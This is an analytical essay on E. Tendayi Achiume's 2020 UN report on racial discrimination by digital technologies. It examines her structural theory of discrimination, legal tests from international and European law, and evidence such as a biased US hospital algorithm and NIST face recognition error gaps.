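# E. Tendayi Achiume on racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies

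## Achiume, her United Nations post and the 2020 report

E. Tendayi Achiume is a Zambian-born international lawyer who works on racism, refugees and migration. From November 2017 to November 2022 she was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on that subject. Her main contribution to the debate about AI is *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020), a report to the Council dated 18 June 2020. In it, she argues that software which ranks, sorts and predicts people can breach the international ban on racial discrimination even when nobody who built or bought it meant to discriminate. She concludes that states must respond with binding rules and cannot leave the matter to company ethics codes.

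Most of her career has had little to do with computers. She grew up moving around southern Africa, earned a law degree at Yale in 2008, then clerked for a year at South Africa's Constitutional Court. From September 2009 she was a staff attorney at Lawyers for Human Rights in Johannesburg, where her clients included asylum seekers. Many had fled economic collapse or armed conflict and did not fit the legal definition of a refugee. In a Stanford Law School profile, *Reimagining International Law to Combat Racism and Exclusion*, she recalls her frustration at how "rigid and disconnected" the law was from her clients' lives, and her growing sense that the legal frameworks were part of the problem.

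Achiume turned to academic work after nine months as a litigator in New York. Her *C.V.* (2025) dates her appointment as assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to July 2014 and her promotion to full professor to July 2019, so she held her UN post while at UCLA. She has been a professor at Stanford since July 2024, after two years there as a visitor. In 2023 she won a MacArthur Fellowship, often called the "genius grant", for rethinking basic concepts of international law where racial justice meets global migration, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *E. Tendayi Achiume*. Digital technology is a secondary part of that work, and she approached it with a theory of discrimination she had first developed for refugees.

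### "Beyond Prejudice"

That theory dates from "Beyond Prejudice: Structural Xenophobic Discrimination Against Refugees", her 2014 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*. According to Stanford Law School's summary, she argues that a legal definition of xenophobic discrimination is too narrow if it covers only individual victims of direct and explicit prejudice, and that it should also cover the ways whole systems deny refugees housing and health care.

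Suppose a public clinic asks every patient for a national identity number and turns refugees away because they have none. The receptionist may feel sorry for them, and whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about refugees. A lawyer who looks for hostility will find none and will have no grounds for complaint, even though the refugees still can't see a doctor. On a structural account, the complaint starts from the exclusion, and the staff's state of mind matters much less.

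While the article was in press, Achiume (2013) made a related point for a wider audience in *Emerging Voices*, a post on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. She discussed the attacks on foreigners in South Africa in May 2008, which in two weeks killed 62 people, injured more than 600 and drove over 100,000 from their homes. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had responded to xenophobia of this kind by pressing governments to prosecute hate crimes and running education campaigns for tolerance. Achiume thought both were worthwhile but inadequate on their own, because neither addressed poverty and inequality. She cited an econometric study that found a statistically significant link between xenophobic violence and the local ratio of people on low or middle incomes to people on low or no incomes, and a qualitative study that identified unemployment, housing scarcity and competition between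 shopkeepers as motives. She wrote that politicians who scapegoat migrants and criminal opportunism also contributed.

The post and the article make separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. In the post, Achiume tries to explain where hostility comes from. That is a question for social science, and a correlation in one country is modest support for a general answer. The article's claim is about what the law should count as discrimination, and it would stand even if poverty had no influence on xenophobia. She later applied this legal claim to algorithms, which have no hostility to explain.

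In *Xenophobic Discrimination* (2024), Shreya Atrey, an Oxford human rights lawyer, objects to Achiume's defining xenophobic discrimination as discrimination on the ground of foreignness. Discrimination law normally works with a list of grounds such as sex or race, each of which has to pick out a reasonably definite characteristic and group. Atrey argues that foreignness picks out neither because it is made up of other grounds, and a person may seem foreign through a combination of race, nationality and other things. She would identify the wrong by its harm, which is the exclusion of people from the social, economic and political life of the place where they live. Her objection to the definition is fair, but it leaves the central argument of "Beyond Prejudice" intact and arguably extends it, since a test of harm depends even less on motive.

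By 2020 the structural account had become Achiume's standard starting point. Achiume (2020), in *Race, Refugees and International Law*, a handbook chapter that she posted a month after the date on the technology report, puts a "structural and intersectional" account of discrimination first, as the basis for any legal analysis of race and refugees. ("Intersectional" means attentive to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, for instance as women and as members of a minority.)

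### What a Special Rapporteur can and cannot do

The Council's predecessor created the mandate on racism in 1993, and Achiume was the first woman to hold it, according to Stanford Law School (2024). When she presented the 2020 report, UN News noted in *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination* that she was neither on the UN's staff nor on its payroll. She did the work alongside a full-time university job.

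The post gives its holder a platform and considerable freedom to choose subjects. Achiume's C.V. lists fourteen thematic reports to the Council or the General Assembly, on subjects as varied as mining, antisemitic violence, reparations for slavery and climate change. Four of them deal with digital technology. A rapporteur also visits countries, with the government's agreement, and reports on what she finds. Achiume went to the United Kingdom, Morocco, Qatar and the Netherlands, and she drew on the British visit for one of the examples in the 2020 report, a London police database of suspected gang members. A rapporteur can also submit briefs in legal cases as an outside expert. Achiume did so in France on racial profiling, in Denmark on the treatment of "non-western" migrants and in India on the deportation of Rohingya refugees.

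Achiume's reports as Special Rapporteur did not bind states, and she had no power to fine companies, strike down laws or award compensation to victims. Where she writes in the 2020 report that states "must" do something, they are legally obliged to do it only if existing law already requires it. Some of her recommendations restate treaty duties. Others are her interpretation of what those duties imply for technology that the treaties' drafters never saw, and governments may dispute that interpretation.

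The expert can recommend action, but the decision rests with member states. Events in the month of the report showed these limits. On 16 June 2020 Achiume published an article calling on the UN to set up a commission of inquiry into racism and policing in the United States. The Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the subject that month but did not set up a commission. By her account, European states and Australia watered down a strong draft resolution and blocked the inquiry on the ground that the United States is a liberal democracy.

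### The Convention

The post carries no authority to make law, so the 2020 report's legal weight comes chiefly from the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, a 1965 treaty. States that join it promise not to practise racial discrimination and to work towards eliminating it in their societies. The treaty's definition of discrimination covers measures with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. Without that wording, an argument about unintended harm by software would have a much weaker legal basis.

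The Convention binds the states that have joined it, and binds companies only indirectly, through the laws those states make and enforce. States outside the treaty must not discriminate either. Achiume notes that the ban on racial discrimination has become a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside by agreement, and that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The two general human rights covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, also ban racial discrimination.

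The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, a panel of independent experts separate from the Special Rapporteur, monitors compliance with the Convention. It reviews the records of member states, issues general recommendations on what the treaty means, and hears complaints from individuals against states that have accepted that procedure. Like the Special Rapporteur, it cannot enforce its conclusions. Achiume draws on the Committee's work to interpret the Convention. For example, she uses its recommendation on special measures to support the view that the treaty requires equality in fact and covers unintentional discrimination. She also uses its review of China as a source on the surveillance of the Uighurs.

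The treaty has a gap that matters a great deal for Achiume's original subject. It does not apply to distinctions that a state draws between citizens and non-citizens, it leaves nationality law alone unless that law singles out a particular nationality, and it does not contain the word "xenophobia". In Atrey's view, complaints by foreigners therefore stall over whether the treatment was racial. A government that runs a visa-screening system can argue that it is sorting people by citizenship, which the treaty allows. The gap matters less for most of the 2020 report, because its examples come from hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices and seldom depend on citizenship. Achiume left migrants and refugees largely to later reports on borders.

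### Why she wrote the report, and how

In July 2020 Achiume took part in an online discussion at New York University. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Nothing is Inevitable!* (2020), the organisers' account of the event, she said she had written the report partly out of "deep frustration" that UN discussions of technology and human rights dealt with privacy and freedom of expression but gave little attention to equality. She named one of the few exceptions, a report on digital welfare systems by Philip Alston, then the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty.

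The 2020 report itself shows that the complaint needs a little qualification. UN experts had written about race and the internet before, but mostly about online hate and racist groups that use social media to recruit and raise money. Achiume had done so herself in a 2018 report on neo-Nazis. She also cites work on racial data by a UN working group on people of African descent. UN experts had neglected the effects of ordinary automated decisions, such as who gets a job interview, a hospital referral or a visit from the police, and Achiume set out to cover these.

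For the report, Achiume drew on expert meetings hosted by the University of Geneva and two UCLA centres, including the Promise Institute for Human Rights, which she directed at the time. Her C.V. lists a colloquium in Geneva in November 2018 and an expert meeting on racial equality and information technology at the Promise Institute in October 2019, which are probably these meetings. Legal clinics and centres at Harvard and New York University did research for her. She also interviewed researchers and put out a public call for submissions, which campaign groups in particular answered. The Equal Rights Trust wrote about a job-matching system in Paraguay, the Association for Progressive Communications about automated sanitation in India, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition about predictive policing in Los Angeles.

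The report is a synthesis and contains no measurements of Achiume's own. The evidence for its examples varies in strength. A study in *Science* supports the example of an American health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of black patients. The Paraguayan and Indian examples depend largely on what advocacy organisations told her, and the Indian one is a forecast about jobs that automation would destroy.

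If those dates are right, preparation began well before the events that drew attention to the report. In May 2020 George Floyd, a black man, died in police custody in Minneapolis, and protests against racism in policing spread worldwide. Meanwhile, the COVID-19 pandemic was killing members of racial and ethnic minorities at higher rates in many countries, and governments were turning to digital tools to contain it. Achiume submitted the report after the deadline to include recent information, and its opening pages mention the pandemic. When she presented it to the Council in Geneva that summer, she connected it to both crises. According to UN News, she said the response to a "transnational uprising" against racism in law enforcement should include greater scrutiny of digital technology. She also warned that governments were fighting the virus with the same type of technology that had excluded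 minorities in the past.

### What the report covers

The report covers discrimination by race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, including discrimination against indigenous peoples. Achiume concentrates on "networked and predictive" technologies, many of which use large data sets and AI, with some emphasis on decisions that an algorithm makes or helps to make. She discusses risk scores in criminal courts, facial recognition, software that screens job applicants, biometric identity schemes, systems that look for welfare overpayments, and targeted advertising. She also discusses social media, mainly as a channel for racist propaganda, and access to technology, since a group can lose out because a system assesses it badly or because it has no internet connection.

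Nearly all the AI in these examples classifies people or predicts something about them. The report predates the spread of generative AI, which writes text and makes images on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month Achiume's UN term ended. The report comes closest to discussing generative AI in a passage on automated social media accounts that post about immigration or spread antisemitic messages before elections. Much of its legal argument could apply to a chatbot that helps an employer or a benefits office reach decisions, but Achiume did not apply it that way in the report.

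The report also does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. The harms it describes come from systems that governments and companies chose to install and could switch off. Achiume's C.V., which covers her work up to May 2025, shows that she later returned to borders, empire and reparations, and began a book project on how corporations shape borders for profit. It lists a March 2023 keynote to the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, but nothing on loss of control, catastrophic risk or frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. She appears to have taken no public position on those questions, and her position can't be inferred from the 2020 report.

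## Direct, indirect and structural racial discrimination by digital systems

Article 1(1) of the Convention defines racial discrimination as a difference in treatment, such as an exclusion or a preference, "based on" race or a related ground such as descent or national origin. The treatment must have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in some field of public life, such as work or health care. The word "effect" brings unintended harm by software within this definition, though the words "based on" have since proved just as important.

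Achiume sorts her examples into three kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of their race or ethnicity. Facebook used to let advertisers exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities", so a landlord could keep black users from seeing a housing advertisement. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule or system that does not mention race but puts a racial or ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage. Paraguay's job-matching system worked only in Spanish, which fewer than half of the country's rural indigenous people speak. Structural discrimination is exclusion that several systems and institutions produce together across many rights.

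In paragraph 4 of the 2020 report, Achiume describes direct discrimination as "explicitly motivated by intolerance or prejudice". This is too narrow, because European law does not require such a motive. The Dutch law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that the European Court of Human Rights asks whether people in similar situations were treated differently on the basis of an identifiable characteristic, such as ethnic origin. EU law has a similar definition.

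The difference matters for software. Achiume describes a tool from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, that used ethnicity and religion, among other inputs, to estimate which patients would miss an appointment. A clinic that used such a tool to decide whom to double-book might only want fewer empty slots. Under paragraph 4, the clinic's use of the tool would hardly count as direct discrimination, but under the European definition it might well, because ethnicity affects the score. The European definition suits Achiume's argument better, and she seems to assume something like it later in the report, where she discusses racist propaganda under one heading and "direct or indirect" discrimination under another.

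### A hospital algorithm that did not use race

The best evidence in the 2020 report concerns indirect discrimination in American health care. It comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, who had access, rare for outside researchers, to a commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later medical records.

A large academic hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

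The bias came from the target, the quantity the developers trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more. Spending is also easy to find in insurance records, whereas health has no single measure.

As a forecast of spending, the algorithm passed a standard test of fairness called calibration. Let Y be the outcome, R the risk score, and B and W black and white patients. The scores are calibrated across race if

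E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W]

Patients with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their race. This was roughly true for spending. At the median score, black patients cost 5,147 dollars a year and white patients 4,995. But patients with the same score differed in how ill they were. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

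Both results can hold because black patients' medical costs were about 1,800 dollars a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, work and childcare, on distrust of the health system, and on doctors' differing perceptions of black patients. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately would underestimate black patients' needs.

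Achiume explains this mechanism correctly but misstates the result. Read literally, her sentence means that the software overlooked fewer than half as many black patients as white ones, which the study did not find. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital selected automatically. The researchers then simulated a ranking without the health gap, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the black share to 46.5%. The bias had therefore kept out more than half of the black patients who would otherwise have qualified.

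The 46.5% figure measures the size of the bias. A repaired algorithm might not reach it, because the simulation uses illnesses recorded after the algorithm scored the patients. For a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tried them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in what they were trained to predict.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs found in the highest-risk group | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black share of that group |
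|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group. The change made the model better at identifying sick patients, though less accurate at identifying expensive ones. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost then reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

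Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that randomly selected patients with similar scores.

The same problem can arise when an organisation has to turn a vague aim into a number. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that trains software to find "good" employees and defines good as rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the software will give them lower scores, even where they do the job better and the attendance records are accurate.

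### Automated sanitation in India

Achiume also discusses an AI-based sanitation project in India as a case of indirect discrimination. According to the Association for Progressive Communications, the project would eliminate many jobs that Dalits typically do. Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and the Committee reads "descent" in the Convention as including caste. Dalit women in particular often can't find other work, and some Indian states give Dalits priority for sanitation jobs. Achiume concludes that automation would probably affect Dalits disproportionately.

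The prediction is plausible, but calling it discrimination by the software stretches the concept a long way. The hospital algorithm ranked patients and placed black patients too low, whereas a sanitation machine replaces workers without ranking anyone. Those workers happen to be Dalit because caste shaped the job market long before. If replacing them counts as racial discrimination, so does closing a coal mine where most of the miners belong to one ethnic group. Sanitation work can also be dangerous and degrading, so keeping Dalits in it is a poor way to promote equality.

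A sound complaint remains, and it fits better under structural discrimination. Dalits lose from automation because employers in other sectors won't hire them. A government that automates the one sector open to them, and does nothing about the others, makes an existing exclusion worse. The Convention requires special measures for disadvantaged groups when circumstances warrant them, so the obvious demands would be retraining or access to other public jobs. Whether the machines themselves are unlawful depends on what the government does for the people they displace, which Achiume's example doesn't cover.

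### When an unequal effect is lawful

The main objection to Achiume's account, which lawyers generally raise in cases like this one, is that an unequal effect does not by itself break the law. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, a neutral measure that hits one group harder is lawful if it has an "objective and reasonable" justification, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

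The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, interpreted the Convention against racial discrimination differently, and in some ways more strictly, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia over the treatment of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024), a measure that looks neutral can be racial discrimination if "convincing evidence" shows that it disproportionately harms the rights of a racial or ethnic group, unless the harm has an explanation unrelated to race or the other listed grounds. "Mere collateral or secondary effects" on a group are not enough.

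How the judges applied this should worry anyone who relies on Achiume's reading. They accepted that Russian searches, detentions and prosecutions had disproportionately affected Crimean Tatars, and they thought the stated purpose of some measures was a pretext for targeting people over their religious or political affiliation. Yet they found no racial discrimination in these measures, because Ukraine had not convinced them that the measures were based on ethnic origin. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Ukraine v Russian Federation* objects that the majority wrongly treated ethnic origin as separate from political opinion.

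The hospital algorithm would probably fail the European test. Saving money and helping the sick are legitimate aims, but it would be hard to call the original target proportionate once a different one was known to serve those aims with far less racial bias. The result under the International Court's test is less clear. The manufacturer could argue that spending explains the scores and race does not, and a patient could reply that race helps explain the spending. The Court's summary gives no rule for how far back a judge should trace such causes. On a structural reading like Achiume's, the judge would have to trace them, because the immediate cause nearly always looks neutral.

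Achiume's 2020 report does not answer this objection. She writes that indirect discrimination can come from "innocuous and genuinely relevant criteria" that also act as proxies for race, but she gives no test for when relevance is a good enough defence. Her argument that the Convention requires equality in fact is a reason to examine effects, but it doesn't establish which unequal effects are lawful. She could not have known of a judgment from 2024, but the European case law already existed. Adding a proportionality test would repair the omission with little change to her argument. The hospital example would remain strong, and the sanitation example would depend, as it should, on the safety gains and on what the state offered to displaced workers.

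Discrimination by these systems is also hard to prove. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a person refused a loan on a bank's website sees only their own refusal and cannot tell whether the system turns down one ethnic group more often. The bank may not know either. The study of the hospital algorithm succeeded because researchers had tens of thousands of patient records, which an individual complainant would almost never have.

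### Surveillance in China and welfare debts in Australia

For structural discrimination, Achiume looks beyond single decisions to combinations of systems that together undermine many rights. Her clearest example is China's treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic minority. The police stopped Uighurs without cause and scanned their phones at checkpoints, and the state compelled them to give DNA samples and iris scans. According to reports she cites as credible, facial recognition cameras picked out Uighurs by their appearance and recorded where they went. At the same time, the authorities were holding large numbers of people from ethnic minorities in "re-education camps" without charge or trial.

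This is also clearly direct discrimination. If the reports are right, the cameras search for ethnicity, so no one needs to infer discrimination from statistics. China's stated reason, countering religious extremism, would not help it much even under the strict test from the Crimean case. The International Court of Justice called it unjustifiable to apply law enforcement measures to people solely because of an assumption that their ethnic origin makes them prone to crime. The term "structural" also covers the cumulative harm, since a person under this regime loses privacy, free movement and often liberty, and each system helps the others to work.

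Australia's "robo-debt" scheme is weaker support. The government used an automated system to look for welfare overpayments and required recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Achiume reports that the government sent about 20,000 letters a week for six months in 2016 and 2017, and that one investigation estimated that 20% to 40% were false positives. That would mean roughly 100,000 to 200,000 wrong letters.

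She also writes, mistakenly, that the system used machine learning. The debts that an Australian Royal Commission investigated, in an inquiry that ended in 2023, came from income averaging, a simple but bad rule that officials had adopted and automated. No model had learned it from data. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then lived on benefits, averaging gives them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so an honest claimant appears to have underreported their income.

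Achiume's legal argument still holds after the correction, because Article 1(1) applies to a crude formula as much as to AI. Her evidence of a racial effect is the bigger problem. She cites statistics showing that indigenous Australians receive welfare at higher rates than white Australians, and infers that they were harmed most by the errors and were least able to challenge them. She doesn't say how many letters or false debts went to indigenous people. Averaging harms recipients whose earnings rise and fall, and indigenous people's share of that group could be higher or lower than their share of all recipients. She has not shown a racial effect, though one is likely enough to deserve investigation.

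The scheme is also an odd example of a structure, since one government ran it for one purpose. The digital identity systems of Kenya and India fit the definition better. Achiume writes that people in Kenya need the biometric identity scheme to vote, register a birth or a marriage, pay taxes and receive property deeds. An ethnic minority that has trouble enrolling therefore loses access to several rights at once. Here too, she gives no figures for the exclusion.

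### Borders

Achiume's reports on digital borders followed soon afterwards, one to the UN General Assembly in November 2020 and another to the Human Rights Council in 2021. In the second, *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies*, Achiume (2021) argues that borders are a special case because foreigners have fewer legal protections than citizens, and because governments have wide powers over immigration that courts often cannot review.

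Achiume's short essay *Digital Racial Borders*, also from 2021, gives the clearest account of the theory behind both reports. She argues that modern border controls grew out of colonial efforts to govern the movement of non-white people, and that they still allocate mobility by race through rules that do not mention it. Visa rules, for example, name nationalities, which act as a proxy for race. "Asylum seeker" is not a racial category in law, but she argues that it works as one in Europe because most asylum seekers there are not white. Digital systems extend these controls, make them more precise and make them look neutral. In her view, American liberals who had opposed Donald Trump's border wall largely failed to object when Joe Biden proposed "smart" surveillance technology in its place.

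The claim about asylum seekers depends on who is seeking asylum, so it can be checked and could change with the next war. It also faces the problem from the Crimean case. A government will say that it treats asylum seekers differently because of their immigration status, and a court that accepted political opposition as a separate explanation may accept that one too. Achiume asserts that these violations "cannot be dismissed as permissible distinctions between citizens and non-citizens". She is right about some of her examples, but the Convention does not fully support her claim about others.

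Irish airports are a hard case for Achiume. Travellers with electronic passports from the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland may use automatic gates, while others must see an officer. She points out that the favoured countries are mostly white and affluent. But the gates sort people by the passport they hold now, and the International Court of Justice has said that national origin in the Convention means a person's bond to a national group at birth. The harm of a longer queue is also modest.

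German asylum software is a much better example. The migration office uses a program to convert Arabic names into Latin script. It succeeds for 85% to 90% of applicants with Iraqi or Syrian names, but for only 35% of those with names from the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Achiume got these figures from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German group that litigates over civil liberties. The gap closely follows origin, and Germany could not defend it as a distinction between citizens and non-citizens, because all the applicants are foreigners. A misspelled name can lead to an accusation of giving false information, but a count of asylum claims that failed because of such an error is missing.

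Germany also requires asylum seekers without a valid passport to hand over their phones and other devices so that officials can check their identity or nationality. In 2018 and 2019 the office read 21,505 phones, and about 118, or 0.55%, gave cause for concern. Achiume calls such phone seizures, which several European countries allow, a disproportionate interference with privacy. The 2020 report lacks this sort of reasoning. Such an intrusive search is hard to justify when it finds so little, whichever group is searched, and Achiume adds that it affects some nationalities more than others.

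Other examples concern experiments on people who are in no position to refuse. The EU piloted iBorderCtrl, a system that scanned travellers' faces for signs of lying while they answered questions. Achiume considers the science behind it dubious. She gives no evidence that it misjudged one ethnic group more than another, but she makes a fairly strong structural argument that governments test such systems on foreigners because foreigners have few ways to object.

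The gravest harm she describes is on the border between the United States and Mexico, where surveillance towers with cameras, radar and heat sensors have pushed migrants onto more dangerous routes. Achiume cites a study that linked "smart" border technology to deaths more than doubling, and writes that the dead are almost all black and brown. A rise in deaths after new equipment arrives does not show how much the equipment contributed, because the number of people crossing and the policing of other routes also change. The towers also monitor the reservation of the Tohono O'odham Nation in Arizona, whose residents are an indigenous people living on their own land, so no exception for non-citizens would apply to their surveillance.

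## Why she says technology is never neutral and better engineering is not enough

In part II of her 2020 report, Achiume argues that better engineering will not end racial discrimination by digital systems. The American hospital algorithm is a difficult case for her argument, because its maker removed most of its measured bias by changing what the software predicted. Her argument has four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

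### The argument of part II

Achiume begins by claiming that technology "is never neutral". She writes that it reflects the values and interests of the people who influence its design and use, and the inequalities of their society. Part of this is hard to dispute, because anyone who builds a system for sorting people has to decide what it should predict and which mistakes matter most, and those decisions help some people and harm others.

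A system can fail to be neutral without being racist. Achiume quotes a description of AI systems as "systems of discrimination" because they differentiate, rank and categorise. Software that distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue discriminates in that sense, but not unlawfully. When she presented the report, she told the Council that technology "typically" makes inequalities worse, according to UN News. A list of bad examples can't establish that claim, because it is about most systems.

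Achiume thinks the belief that technology is neutral also does harm. Courts in Buenos Aires use a program called Prometea to suggest rulings in simple cases, such as disputes over taxi licences, and judges approve 96% of its suggestions. Achiume fears that the judges are deferring to a machine they take to be objective. They may be, but judges would also approve most suggestions from a good program handling easy cases, and she has no figures on how many approved rulings were wrong. The legal scholar Priya Gupta, in *Automating Racialization in International Law*, builds on Achiume's work and adds that technical complexity, corporate secrecy and intellectual property law make it hard to find bias in systems that appear neutral.

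Achiume's next premise is that the people who shape these systems are few and unrepresentative. She cites UN figures showing that seven companies (Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba) made up two thirds of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms in 2019. The United States and China had 90% of that value, Africa 1.3% and Latin America 0.2%. Achiume concludes that the values of Silicon Valley shape technology everywhere. The figures show that market value is concentrated, but only three of the seven companies were based in Silicon Valley, and two were Chinese.

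She also describes a "diversity crisis" in the industry, worst at the top. She quotes a study from the AI Now Institute in New York that describes the places that develop large AI systems as "extremely white, affluent, technically oriented, and male". Achiume infers that their products will probably reproduce the same exclusions. She wants states to work with companies, partly through binding law, so that minorities have real power over design and use rather than being token hires. Her inference from staff to product is her weakest step, because she does not compare the products of diverse teams with those of other teams.

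Her premise about profit is more careful. A few rich people fund racist websites on purpose, but most companies only want to make money. She argues that in a racially unequal economy, the most profitable product will usually be compatible with that inequality and will often reinforce it. The hospital algorithm is a good example, because its makers chose to predict spending for ordinary commercial reasons.

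Finally, access to the benefits of technology is unequal. At the time of the report, 22% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 80% in Europe. In the United States, a 2019 survey found that 82% of white adults owned a desktop or laptop computer, compared with 58% of black and 57% of Hispanic adults. These figures are now old. Achiume also sensibly warns that getting minorities online can expose them to more surveillance.

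She concludes that the problem is fundamentally political, social and economic, and "not solely" technical or mathematical. She therefore wants experts on racial discrimination involved at every stage, and affected communities to take part in decisions. The word "solely" makes her conclusion modest, and many engineers would accept it. Her further claim that "more perfect modelling" will not cure discrimination is controversial, because some discrimination comes from errors that engineers can measure and reduce.

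### What "10 to 100 times" refers to

Achiume's main statistical evidence in part II is a face recognition test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

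A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold T, the system declares a match. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. For people in group g, the false positive rate in one-to-one comparisons is

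FPR(g) = P(score ≥ T | two different people in group g)

The "10 to 100 times" figure is the ratio of this rate in one group to the rate in another. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 among Poles and one pair in 1,000 among Nigerians. The ratio is 100, even though the algorithm is right about 99.9% of the Nigerian pairs. Achiume took her wording from *Scientific American*, which wrote that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to "inaccurately identify" a black or East Asian face than a white one. Readers could easily conclude that the software made 10 to 100 times as many mistakes of every kind.

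False negative rates differed much less, usually by a factor below 3, and in the American mugshots, black people had the lowest rate. False positive rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues took this as a sign that the developer's location matters as a proxy for the faces in the training data. Their finding supports Achiume's view that systems reflect where they come from, but it suggests that the training data matters more than the developers' own race. The researchers also could not detect any difference in false positives between groups for some algorithms that search a database.

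NIST did not investigate the causes of the gaps, and it used no surveillance footage, which is what police often have. Its researchers also noted that nobody had formally specified how large a gap would be tolerable in any use of biometrics. Someone other than the engineers who measure the gaps has to decide how large a gap the public should accept.

### The gaps in 2025

Face recognition has improved since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the best error rate in NIST's one-to-one test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. But the gaps between demographic groups remained large. In NIST's March 2025 results, the ten best systems produced, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9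 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

Disadvantages can also combine. With the top system, West African women over 65 had 358 times as many false positives as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were about one in 50 comparisons for the women and one in 15,000 for the men. Such narrow groups contain fewer photographs, so this number is less reliable than the averages. Photographs with the wrong name may also be more common in some countries, which would inflate the ratios. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5.

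NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, covers searches of a database. In its highlighted examples, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as frequent for West African women. In another example, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

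NIST warns that these numbers depend partly on who is in the database, since each extra person is another chance of a false match. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which could explain a small part of the 200. It held less than half as many West African women, so the 19 may well understate how badly that algorithm tells them apart.

### The case for technical fixes

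The face recognition industry draws the opposite conclusion from the same tests. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that if bias were inherent in the technology, no algorithm could have achieved undetectable differences between demographic groups. The association represents companies that sell these systems, but its logic is sound, because one such algorithm is enough to refute the claim that large gaps are unavoidable.

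Later results support it in part. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight leading companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the gaps by race, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had widened, and the other companies had mixed records. Disparities in a different task, estimating age from faces, were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

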